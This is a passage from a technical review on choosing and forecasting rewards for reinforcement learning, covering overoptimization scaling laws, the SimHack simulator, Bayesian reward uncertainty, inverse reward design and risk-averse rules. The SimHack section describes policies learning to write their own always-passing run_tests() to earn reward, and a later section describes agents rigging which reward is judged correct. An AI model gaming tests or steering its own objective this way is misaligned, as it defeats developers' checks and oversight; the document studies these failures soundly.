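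The best evidence for the curves comes from best-of-N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats, then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. They extended the reinforcement learning fits to larger divergences too, but they had already seen data from that range when they chose the formula. They advise caution about extrapolating further, because a more capable policy might deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the formula might then no longer hold.

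*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, which made the formula look less certain. The two can agree over the measured range and still predict different later scores.

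Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve and add the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution, with only comparisons between answers as a guide. The gain then has an upper limit:

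$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of gold reward, and $p$ the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ comes from the inequality $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which holds for every positive $t$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises the right side, giving $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had measured. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit.

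Peak gold reward rises very slowly with more data. Squaring the number of comparisons $M$, for example from 600 to 360,000, multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.41. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well. For the smallest model under best-of-N, it explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$. These tests used best-of-N and the reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't cover training a policy for thousands of steps.

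### Long forecasts under a fixed reward

The longest successful extrapolations come from training on problems with checkable answers. Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate, and $A$ is the level at which progress stops. The model has made half of its total gain at $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. With $B = 2$, close to the value fitted for the paper's own training recipe, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

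One study trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. A curve fitted to the pass rates between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

Fitted curves also correctly predicted some cases in which early scores favour the wrong option. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher final pass rate, as the extrapolation predicted. Large batches also started behind small ones and overtook them. On this evidence, it is better to compare predicted final scores than current ones. But most of the fits used half of the target budget, so the method saves at most half of each run, whereas ORSO makes its first decisions after a hundredth of a run.

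These forecasts were easy in one respect, because the policy was rewarded for correct answers and evaluated on correct answers to similar problems. It had little opportunity to raise one score without the other. Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes became unstable with more compute, and they claim predictability only for the stable ones.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same curve on skills outside the training data. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

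They also compared the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic one, which rises with the logarithm of compute and never levels off. The two were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A designer could not have known from the early data which curve to trust. Results from another model would not have settled the question either, since Qwen and Gemma models trained on identical mathematics data moved in opposite directions on many other tasks.

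### SimHack: simulating the training run

A single curve cannot represent a policy that discovers a trick halfway through training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead simulates how a policy's behaviour and incentives change together.

Deng and colleagues train models to write code for LeetCode problems in an environment with a deliberate loophole. In the main version, the prompt tells the model that run_tests() will check its solution but doesn't show that function, so the model can write its own version that always passes. An answer earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the fake ones. The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step at which the model hacks in at least half of its answers.

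SimHack doesn't simulate the network itself. It keeps three probabilities for each prompt, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the probabilities from answers that the model gives before training.
2. It takes the prompts scheduled for the next step and randomly draws a set of correct, hacking and other answers for each.
3. It compares each answer's reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
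4. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch, because learning to hack one problem can encourage hacking on another.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, and simulates the whole run 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The update in step 4 works on log-odds. Let $\Delta_t$ record how far training has shifted the log-odds of correct answers and hacks, relative to other answers, for every prompt. The direction of the next shift is

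$$g_t = A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the shifts so far, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just drawn, through effects that SimHack learns from a few real reference runs. It then smooths the shifts over time and scales them by the learning rate.

The incentive to hack depends on what else the policy can do. Suppose one of 16 answers to a hard problem is a hack and the other 15 fail. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others, and the hack gets +3.9. On an easier problem with one hack, eight correct answers and seven failures, the same hack gets only +0.9. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over sooner when training began with easy problems. They suggest a similar explanation, that this order leaves the hard problems until later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

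### How well SimHack predicts hacking

Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours to collect 325 training runs with 33 settings and over 19.3 million answers. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in prompt order, number of answers per prompt and learning rate.

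The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached the threshold, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%, which is still good for a forecast across models of such different sizes.

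They also used SimHack to choose among prompt orders. They ran real training with four orders they had designed and selected using the simulator, and with four standard ones. Training with the selected orders lasted 96.6% longer on average before hacking dominated than training with the standard ones. Before that point, the rate of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

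The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 each. For the initial estimates, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, roughly as many as twenty ordinary runs of the larger model generate. A designer can reuse these estimates for every recipe that starts from the same model, so the method saves compute when there are many recipes to compare.

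SimHack varies the training recipe but keeps the reward the same, so it doesn't yet show whether performance under alternative rewards can be predicted. Step 3 of its calculation uses rewards, and someone could substitute those from another candidate reward function. But the learned effects might not carry over, and Deng and colleagues did not test this. The method also can't predict a hack unless the hack is already known, a detector can recognise it, and it occurs in the reference runs.

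### Repeated runs of the same recipe

Even understanding a reward perfectly would not make a perfect forecast possible, because training involves chance. If a policy hacks a problem 1% of the time, a batch of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing a hack that training can reinforce, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. So the hack may appear early in one run and much later in another.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of such luck by training each of their eight recipes ten times and using five of the runs to predict the other five. The predicted median onset was off by 23.5% on average, and the rank correlation was 0.67. For the recipe that left the most easily hacked problems until last, the error was 44.5%. SimHack did better than the five real runs because its 100 simulations average out much more of the luck.

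The same comparison limits how accurate any forecast could look. If it used averages instead of medians, each group of five would be half as far from the average of all ten runs as from the other group. Even a forecast equal to the ten-run average would therefore miss by around 12%, so SimHack's 11.3% is about as small an error as this test can detect.

Other measures vary less. Across three repeated runs, Khatri and colleagues found a margin of about 0.02 in the final pass rate $A$. That margin is small enough to trust an increase like the one from 0.52 to 0.61 that they got by raising the numerical precision of the model's last layer, but too large to distinguish 0.60 from 0.61.

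Suppose two rewards lead to average scores 10% apart, and single runs of each have a standard deviation of 25%. Comparing one run of each would rank the better reward higher only 61% of the time. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 34 runs of each. A forecast that disagrees with one finished run may therefore still be right about the reward, and a designer who trains only one agent on the chosen reward may get a poor result even if the reward is good.

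### An experiment that would settle it

The longest-range forecasts all extended a curve or simulated a recipe under the same reward that had produced their data. Wang and colleagues did change the reward, but for the planted edits, only their forecasts of formatting and length stayed accurate. The evidence supports long-range forecasts of a score that the reward measures directly and of behaviours whose incentives stay stable, but not yet of which new reward will produce the best policy on a separate metric.

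To settle the question, a team could train ten full runs on each of eight candidate rewards for one task, starting from the same policy and changing only the reward. Some of the rewards should be ones the team expects to start well and end badly. Before training, the team would publish two rankings of the rewards, one based on samples from the starting policy and the other on a simulator fitted to other rewards. It would then rank the rewards using curves fitted to the first 1%, 10% and 50% of each run, and compare all the rankings with the final scores on the evaluation metric. Comparing one half of each reward's runs with the other half would show how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

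If rankings from the first 10% of training matched the final ranking about as closely as rankings from two halves of the runs matched each other, early signals would be good enough for choosing rewards on that kind of task. If the match remained poor until 50% of training, the changing incentives would matter more than the smoothness of the curves, and forecasting would save little compute. At 49 GPU-hours per run, the 80 runs would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, less than half of what Deng and colleagues used for their collection.

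## Weighting predicted performance by the probability of each reward

The forecasts so far assume that the designer knows how to judge the trained agent. Sometimes the designer has several rewards that might each describe what they want, and a policy that does well under one does badly under another. The delivery firm, for example, may not know how much a broken parcel costs it. The firm can predict how each policy would do under each reward, but then it has to combine those predictions into a single number.

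The usual way is to weight each prediction by the probability that its reward is the right one:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_i p_i\,V^{\pi}(R_i)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(R_i)$ is the return policy $\pi$ would get under reward $R_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that $R_i$ is right. These probabilities express beliefs about what the designer wants, whereas the selection probabilities in Exp3 are used only to choose which candidate to train next.

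| Policy | Value under R1 (70% likely) | Value under R2 (30% likely) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

B has the higher expected score, even though R1 is more likely and A scores twice as much as B under it, because A does so badly under R2. If R1 has probability $p$, A's expected score is $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ and B's is always 5, so A is better only when $p$ is above 0.75. The designer therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether $p$ is above 0.75.

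### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Now multiply every value under R2 by 0.1. An agent trained on R2 alone would have the same best policy as before. But A now scores $0.7\times 10 - 0.3\times 1 = 6.7$ and B scores $0.7\times 5 + 0.3\times 0.5 = 3.65$, so A wins easily. The weighted score therefore depends on how much a point of R1 is worth in points of R2, which neither reward can settle by itself. (Adding a constant to every policy's value under R2 is harmless, because it raises all the weighted scores equally.)

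One way to set the scale is to give the worst policy 0 and the best policy 1 under each reward. In the original example, A then gets 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, B gets the reverse, and A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. This treats the 15-point gap under R2 as no more important than the 5-point gap under R1, which would be a serious mistake if R2 describes a disaster. The result also depends on which policies are on the list. If we add a policy worth −90 under R1 and 5 under R2, B beats A by 0.97 to 0.70, even though nobody would use the new policy. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a sample has a similar weakness, because a different sample can give a different scale.

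A better approach is to find a unit that means the same thing under every reward. The delivery firm's two rewards both give 1 point per parcel and differ only in how they score breakages, so the firm can measure everything in parcels. If the rewards share no unit, the designer has to compare them directly, for instance by deciding how large a gain under R1 would justify a 10-point loss if R2 were right.

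### Why one average reward is enough

With a common scale and fixed probabilities, the designer can replace all the rewards with their average, $\bar R = \sum_i p_i R_i$. The proof only rearranges a sum:

$$\sum_i p_i V^{\pi}(R_i) = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i p_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = V^{\pi}(\bar R)$$

The middle step works because the $p_i$ are constants and how often the policy visits each state doesn't depend on which reward is right. The policy with the best weighted score is therefore the best policy for $\bar R$, and the designer can look for it by training one agent instead of one per reward. A KL penalty doesn't change this, since it is the same under every reward. For language models, the ideal policy for $\bar R$ is PoEM's product of the separately trained policies, weighted by the probabilities.

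In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy also has the lowest expected regret. The best achievable value under each reward doesn't depend on the policy chosen, so maximising expected value also minimises expected regret. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same result. In the example, B has a regret of 5 if R1 is right and 0 if R2 is right, giving an expected regret of 3.5. A has a regret of 0 if R1 is right and 15 if R2 is right, giving an expected regret of 4.5.

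*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that replacing an unknown reward with its probability-weighted average preserves expected utility but not regret. B is the best policy for the average reward, so its regret appears to be zero when it is actually 3.5.

That 3.5 is also the largest reduction in score a designer should accept to find out which reward is right. Suppose the agent can ask which reward is right and always get the true answer, but asking lowers its score by 1. If it then follows A when the answer is R1 and B when it is R2, its weighted score is $0.7\times 9 + 0.3\times 4 = 7.5$, including the reduction for asking. An agent trained on the fixed average reward would never ask, because under that reward A scores 4 and B scores 5 whatever the answer. The identity doesn't cover this case, since what the agent does after asking depends on which reward is right.

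### Averaging rewards and averaging results

It is easy to confuse the weighted score with another average, the expected result of drawing one reward at random and training on it. Write $F$ for the evaluation metric and $\mathcal{A}(R)$ for the policy that training on $R$ produces. In general,

$$\sum_i p_i\,F(\mathcal{A}(R_i)) \;\ne\; F\Big(\mathcal{A}\Big(\sum_i p_i R_i\Big)\Big)$$

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a charging dock at each end, and the metric is whether it reaches either dock. One reward gives 1 for a step left and −1 for a step right, and the other does the opposite. Both also subtract 0.1 for any step. A robot trained on either reward reaches a dock every time, so choosing one of the two at random gives a 100% success rate. If the two rewards are instead averaged with equal weight, the left and right terms cancel and only the 0.1 penalty for moving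 remains. The best policy is then to stand still, so the success rate is zero.

The average can also beat the random draw. In the earlier delivery example, the careful robot is the better earner once the penalty per breakage exceeds 1.5. Let one reward have no penalty and the other a penalty of 3:

| Chance of the reward with no penalty | Penalty in the average reward | Repeat customers, average reward | Repeat customers, random draw |
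|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 | 85% | 79% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 70% | 76% |

Whether to average depends on what the rewards are for. If the corridor rewards are two guesses about which direction the designer cares about, standing still is the best response to a 50–50 belief. If they are two training aids for reaching a dock, averaging removes what made each one useful, so the designer should predict the metric for each separately.

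### Learning the probabilities from an expert

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gets the probabilities by watching someone who already does the task well. It starts with a prior, the probability of each reward before any evidence, and raises the probability of rewards that make the expert's actions look sensible. Ramachandran and Amir assume that an expert in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

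$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\alpha\,Q^{*}(s,a,R)}$$

where $Q^{*}$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. Multiplying these probabilities over the observed actions and then by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

Suppose R1 and R2 start out equally likely, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the expert chooses A over B once. The formula gives that choice a 62% chance under R1 and an 18% chance under R2, so the probability of R1 rises to $62/(62+18)$, or about 77%, which is enough to make A the better choice. But if R2's values were a tenth as large, the expert would choose A 46% of the time under R2, and the probability of R1 would rise only to 57%. The scale of the rewards therefore affects the probabilities as well as the values they multiply.

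For a realistic task nobody can list every reward, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with a random walk through the space of rewards. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, their method did substantially better at recovering rewards and policies than an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) describes a method that uses such samples to tabulate each policy's loss under each sampled reward, then picks the policy with the lowest expected loss.

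The answer depends on the model of the expert. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the framework accepts any such model, and each gives a different likelihood. Researchers also disagree about how to use the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer its mean to the single most probable reward, which can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a concern that the best policy for the mean reward may be inconsistent with what the expert did. The corridor example shows how this could happen. A designer who wants the highest expected value should still use the mean, but one who mainly wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour has reason to prefer a single reward that explains it.

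### Inverse reward design

A designer may have no expert to watch but will usually have written a reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat that reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment the designers have in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes this as the assumption that the designer approximately solves the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues. Inverse reward design infers the designer's goal from that solution, which is the written reward.

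Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^{*}$ the weights that they really want, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. An agent that plans with $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ collects average feature totals $\tilde\phi$. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(c\;w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

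where $c$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones is

$$P(w^{*}=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(c\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The constant $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. It keeps the method from favouring weights under which all behaviour scores highly.

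Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training environment has a short route over grass and a long route over dirt, and the designer can write one of two rewards, one leading the robot to take each route. If grass is harmful, the true reward is −10 for the short route and −6 for the long one. If grass is harmless, it is −4 for the short route and still −6 for the long one. The designer writes the reward that leads to the long route. With $c = 0.5$, they would do so 88% of the time if grass is harmful and 27% of the time if it is harmless, so their choice raises the probability that grass is harmful from 50% to 77%.

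Suppose the robot later encounters lava. The training environment had none, so the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. Weights that punish lava and weights that ignore it therefore explain the designer's choice equally well, and their relative probabilities remain the same as in the prior. Even if the designer's formula gives lava a weight of zero, the robot has learned nothing about lava, though it has learned something about grass.

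Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ requires knowing how an agent would behave under every reward the designer could have written, so finding the probabilities requires the same kind of forecasts that they are meant to weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two shortcuts. The first is to solve the planning problem for only a random sample of alternative rewards. The second is to sum over possible paths instead of possible rewards, which amounts to assuming that the designer gave $c$ demonstrations of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces.

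### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of cells were lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava when it took the designer's reward literally and when it used inverse reward design and then planned cautiously.

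In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but the designer's reward ignored it. A second version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, the first sensor registered lava as the target and the second registered it as grass, so a reward that relied on the first sensor sent the robot into the lava. The cautious robot largely avoided lava in both versions. In the second, it preferred a target on which the two sensors agreed.

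In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and saw 50 numbers for each cell. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because many weightings of the 50 numbers fitted the training terrain equally well and some of them gave lava a very low reward. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier for the three known terrains and based the reward on its output. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target before the robot could consider how uncertain the reward was.

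These are small tests with linear rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. They also assume that the designer's mistakes have no systematic bias.

The result depended on cautious planning. If positive and negative weights on lava are equally likely under the prior, the average weight is zero, and a robot that plans with the average reward crosses lava as readily as one that takes the designer's formula literally. The posterior includes rewards that penalize lava, but averaging cancels them against rewards that favor it.

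### Averaging, worst case and risk aversion

The best argument for averaging is that no other rule has a higher expected value, if the probabilities and the scale are right. It suits a designer who makes many such choices and can recover from a bad one. However, high scores under the other rewards can outweigh a small chance of disaster. Averaging several reward models has the same weakness, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains: if one of them scores a response too high, training can exploit the error even when the others are accurate. Suppose four reward models give a trick response 0.2 and a fifth gives it 5. Its average is 1.16, which is higher than that of an honest response that all five score at 1.

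The worst-case rule chooses the policy with the highest minimum value across the rewards. It needs a list of rewards but no probabilities, and in the example above it rejects the trick as long as one reward model gives it a low score. However, a single far-fetched reward on the list can determine the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

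Unlike averaging, the worst-case rule needs a common zero point. In the first example, it picks B, whose lowest value is 5, over A, whose lowest is −10. Adding 20 to every value under R2 doesn't change how R2 ranks the options, but it raises A's lowest value to 10 while B's stays at 5, so the rule now picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in Lavaland and got the best results by setting the value of the average behaviour in the training environment to zero under every reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does something similar for language models by setting each reward's average to zero under the policy that produced the data.

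Risk-averse rules lie between the two. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share of the possibilities:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\big[V^{\pi}(R)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is plain averaging, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the worst cases count. Suppose R1 is 90% likely. A then averages 8 and B averages 5. A's worst 20% of cases are the 10% where R2 is right and another 10% where R1 is right, so its CVaR is $(−10+10)/2 = 0$. B's is 5. A scores higher when $8\lambda > 5$, or $\lambda > 0.625$. Including CVaR protects against being wrong about the reward, while the lower bounds for logged data protect against noise in estimating a single metric.

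Brown and colleagues tested the rule on a factory machine that ages through four stages. Replacing its parts is expensive, while leaving them alone is usually cheap but occasionally extremely expensive. They sampled 2,000 possible sets of costs and defined the bad cases as the worst 1%. Optimizing for the average produced a policy that never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy replaced parts some of the time in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ slightly reduced expected return but gave much better results in the bad cases.

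In another test, an expert crossed a grid on white cells only, which left the penalty for red cells unclear. Averaging produced a policy that took a shortcut through red cells. Applying CVaR to the total return still allowed a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty. When Brown and colleagues applied CVaR to the return relative to the expert's, the policy avoided red cells entirely. A designer who wants a cautious policy therefore also has to choose what to compare its return with.

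Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous environments with unknown dynamics. The agent scores each batch of attempts under every sampled reward, finds the rewards under which the current policy does worst, and gives them extra weight in the next update. This requires more scoring but no additional attempts. Because the weights change as the policy changes, no single average reward can replace the whole set from the start, and the result is harder to forecast. The rule also depends on rare cases, where the probabilities are least reliable. In the machine example, only 20 of the 2,000 samples made up the worst 1%.

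Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put averaging and the worst case into one formula for language models. They imagine an opponent who can shift probability towards low scores but pays for each shift in KL divergence. The score to use in training is then

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \;\approx\; \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

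where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the possible rewards for a response. The approximation is exact if they follow a normal distribution. A large $\beta$ gives the average and a small one approaches the worst case. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64:

| β | Exact score | Approximation |
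|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation falls far below the lowest score from any of the ten. Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend it as the default for small sets of reward models, because such sets give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. With five models, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%. They set $\beta$ to the KL penalty coefficient to avoid choosing another setting, but acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

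The paper is theoretical and includes no training runs. From different assumptions, it also derives a mirror-image formula in which uncertainty raises the score, so the mathematics doesn't show that a designer should be cautious. None of these rules helps if all the reward models make the same mistake, because the models then agree and the uncertainty looks small.

Averaging is a reasonable default for choosing among trained policies when every outcome is tolerable and the scale is credible. If a policy would be catastrophic under one plausible reward, a risk-averse rule is worth the loss in expected value. The worst-case rule makes most sense when the list of rewards is short and the designer takes each one seriously.

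### When the agent can change the probabilities

So far the agent's actions have had no effect on the probabilities. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn which reward is right while they are already trying to earn it. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations. The probability $P(R\mid h)$ now depends on what the agent did, so the agent can raise its score by making an easy reward look like the right one.

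Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the first answer. Banking is the easier reward and is worth 10, while medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother to get the higher score. The child then chooses the reward without learning which one is right.

Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both the banker and doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. The child gives up reward whichever career is right, in order to influence the answer.

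Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for avoiding this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R \quad\text{is the same for every }\pi$$

They require this from every point in the history onwards. The truthful question in the A and B example meets the condition because it moves the probability of R1 to 100% seven times in ten and to 0% otherwise, which averages to the original 70%.

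The second condition is stronger. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts:

$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking either one reveals the same answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds of each answer are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent can determine the answer when the parents disagree.

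An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns a point if the other side wins instead. The chance of a reward for white winning is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and deliberately loses.

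Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty as the child did. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards leads to that sacrifice.

To fix this, they define the right reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write it itself. It has no reason to interfere if it is told to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, because writing its own message gives it no information about what the person would have written.

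The researchers tested this in a small grid world in which the agent had to walk to a parent to ask. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the father was nearer than the mother. An agent that asked nobody treated the two careers as equally likely. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as the correct one.

| What the parents would answer | Ordinary agent, by its own measure | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward | Agent with the remedy |
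|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided asking anyone, because the answer would have ruled out the banker's 10 points. In the third, it asked the father because that saved a few steps, but this went wrong whenever the parents disagreed.

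The remedy requires a precise definition of the default policy and of what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the probabilities before training starts, which restores the average-reward identity. But the agent then has no reason to ask which reward is right, even when a truthful answer would be worth up to 3.5 points, as in the A and B example.

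## Does the best predicted score identify a good reward?

Suppose the delivery firm compares 16 candidate rewards and picks the one with the highest predicted repeat-order rate, 90%. The prediction may be too high, and the trained robot may reach only 75%. The robot may reach 90% but do badly once the firm switches to another learning algorithm or another part of town. Or it may stay at 90% while forcing pedestrians off the pavement, which the firm's metric doesn't record. These problems need different tests and remedies.

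### The highest prediction is usually too high

A reward is more likely to have the highest predicted score if its prediction is too high. The highest predicted score therefore tends to be an overestimate, even if each prediction is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

If the candidates are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the top prediction is too high on average by about 1.0 standard deviations of the error with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.5 with 96. For example, if 16 rewards would all lead to a 60% success rate and the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the top prediction will average about 78%. That could persuade a designer to replace an agent that already succeeds 70% of the time with one that would succeed only 60% of the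 time.

The excess shrinks when the candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. With no gap between the values, the excess is 0.85 standard deviations. With gaps of one standard deviation it is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. With gaps of two it is 0.21, and the best option wins 92% of the time. (A simulation error had made the excess look much smaller in the original paper.)

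Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each prediction with a prior belief about how good the candidates are likely to be. Let $y_i$ be the predicted score of candidate $i$ and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of its error. If true scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate of the candidate's true score is

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(y_i-\mu)$$

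This is called shrinkage because it pulls every prediction towards the mean, and pulls noisier predictions further. Suppose the 16 predictions average 60%, and the standard deviation is 5 points for the true scores and 10 for the prediction errors. The fraction is then $25/(25+100) = 0.2$, so a top prediction of 80% becomes $60 + 0.2\times 20 = 64\%$. If the prior is right, the estimate is correct on average whatever the prediction was, so picking the reward with the highest estimate no longer means overestimating its score on average.

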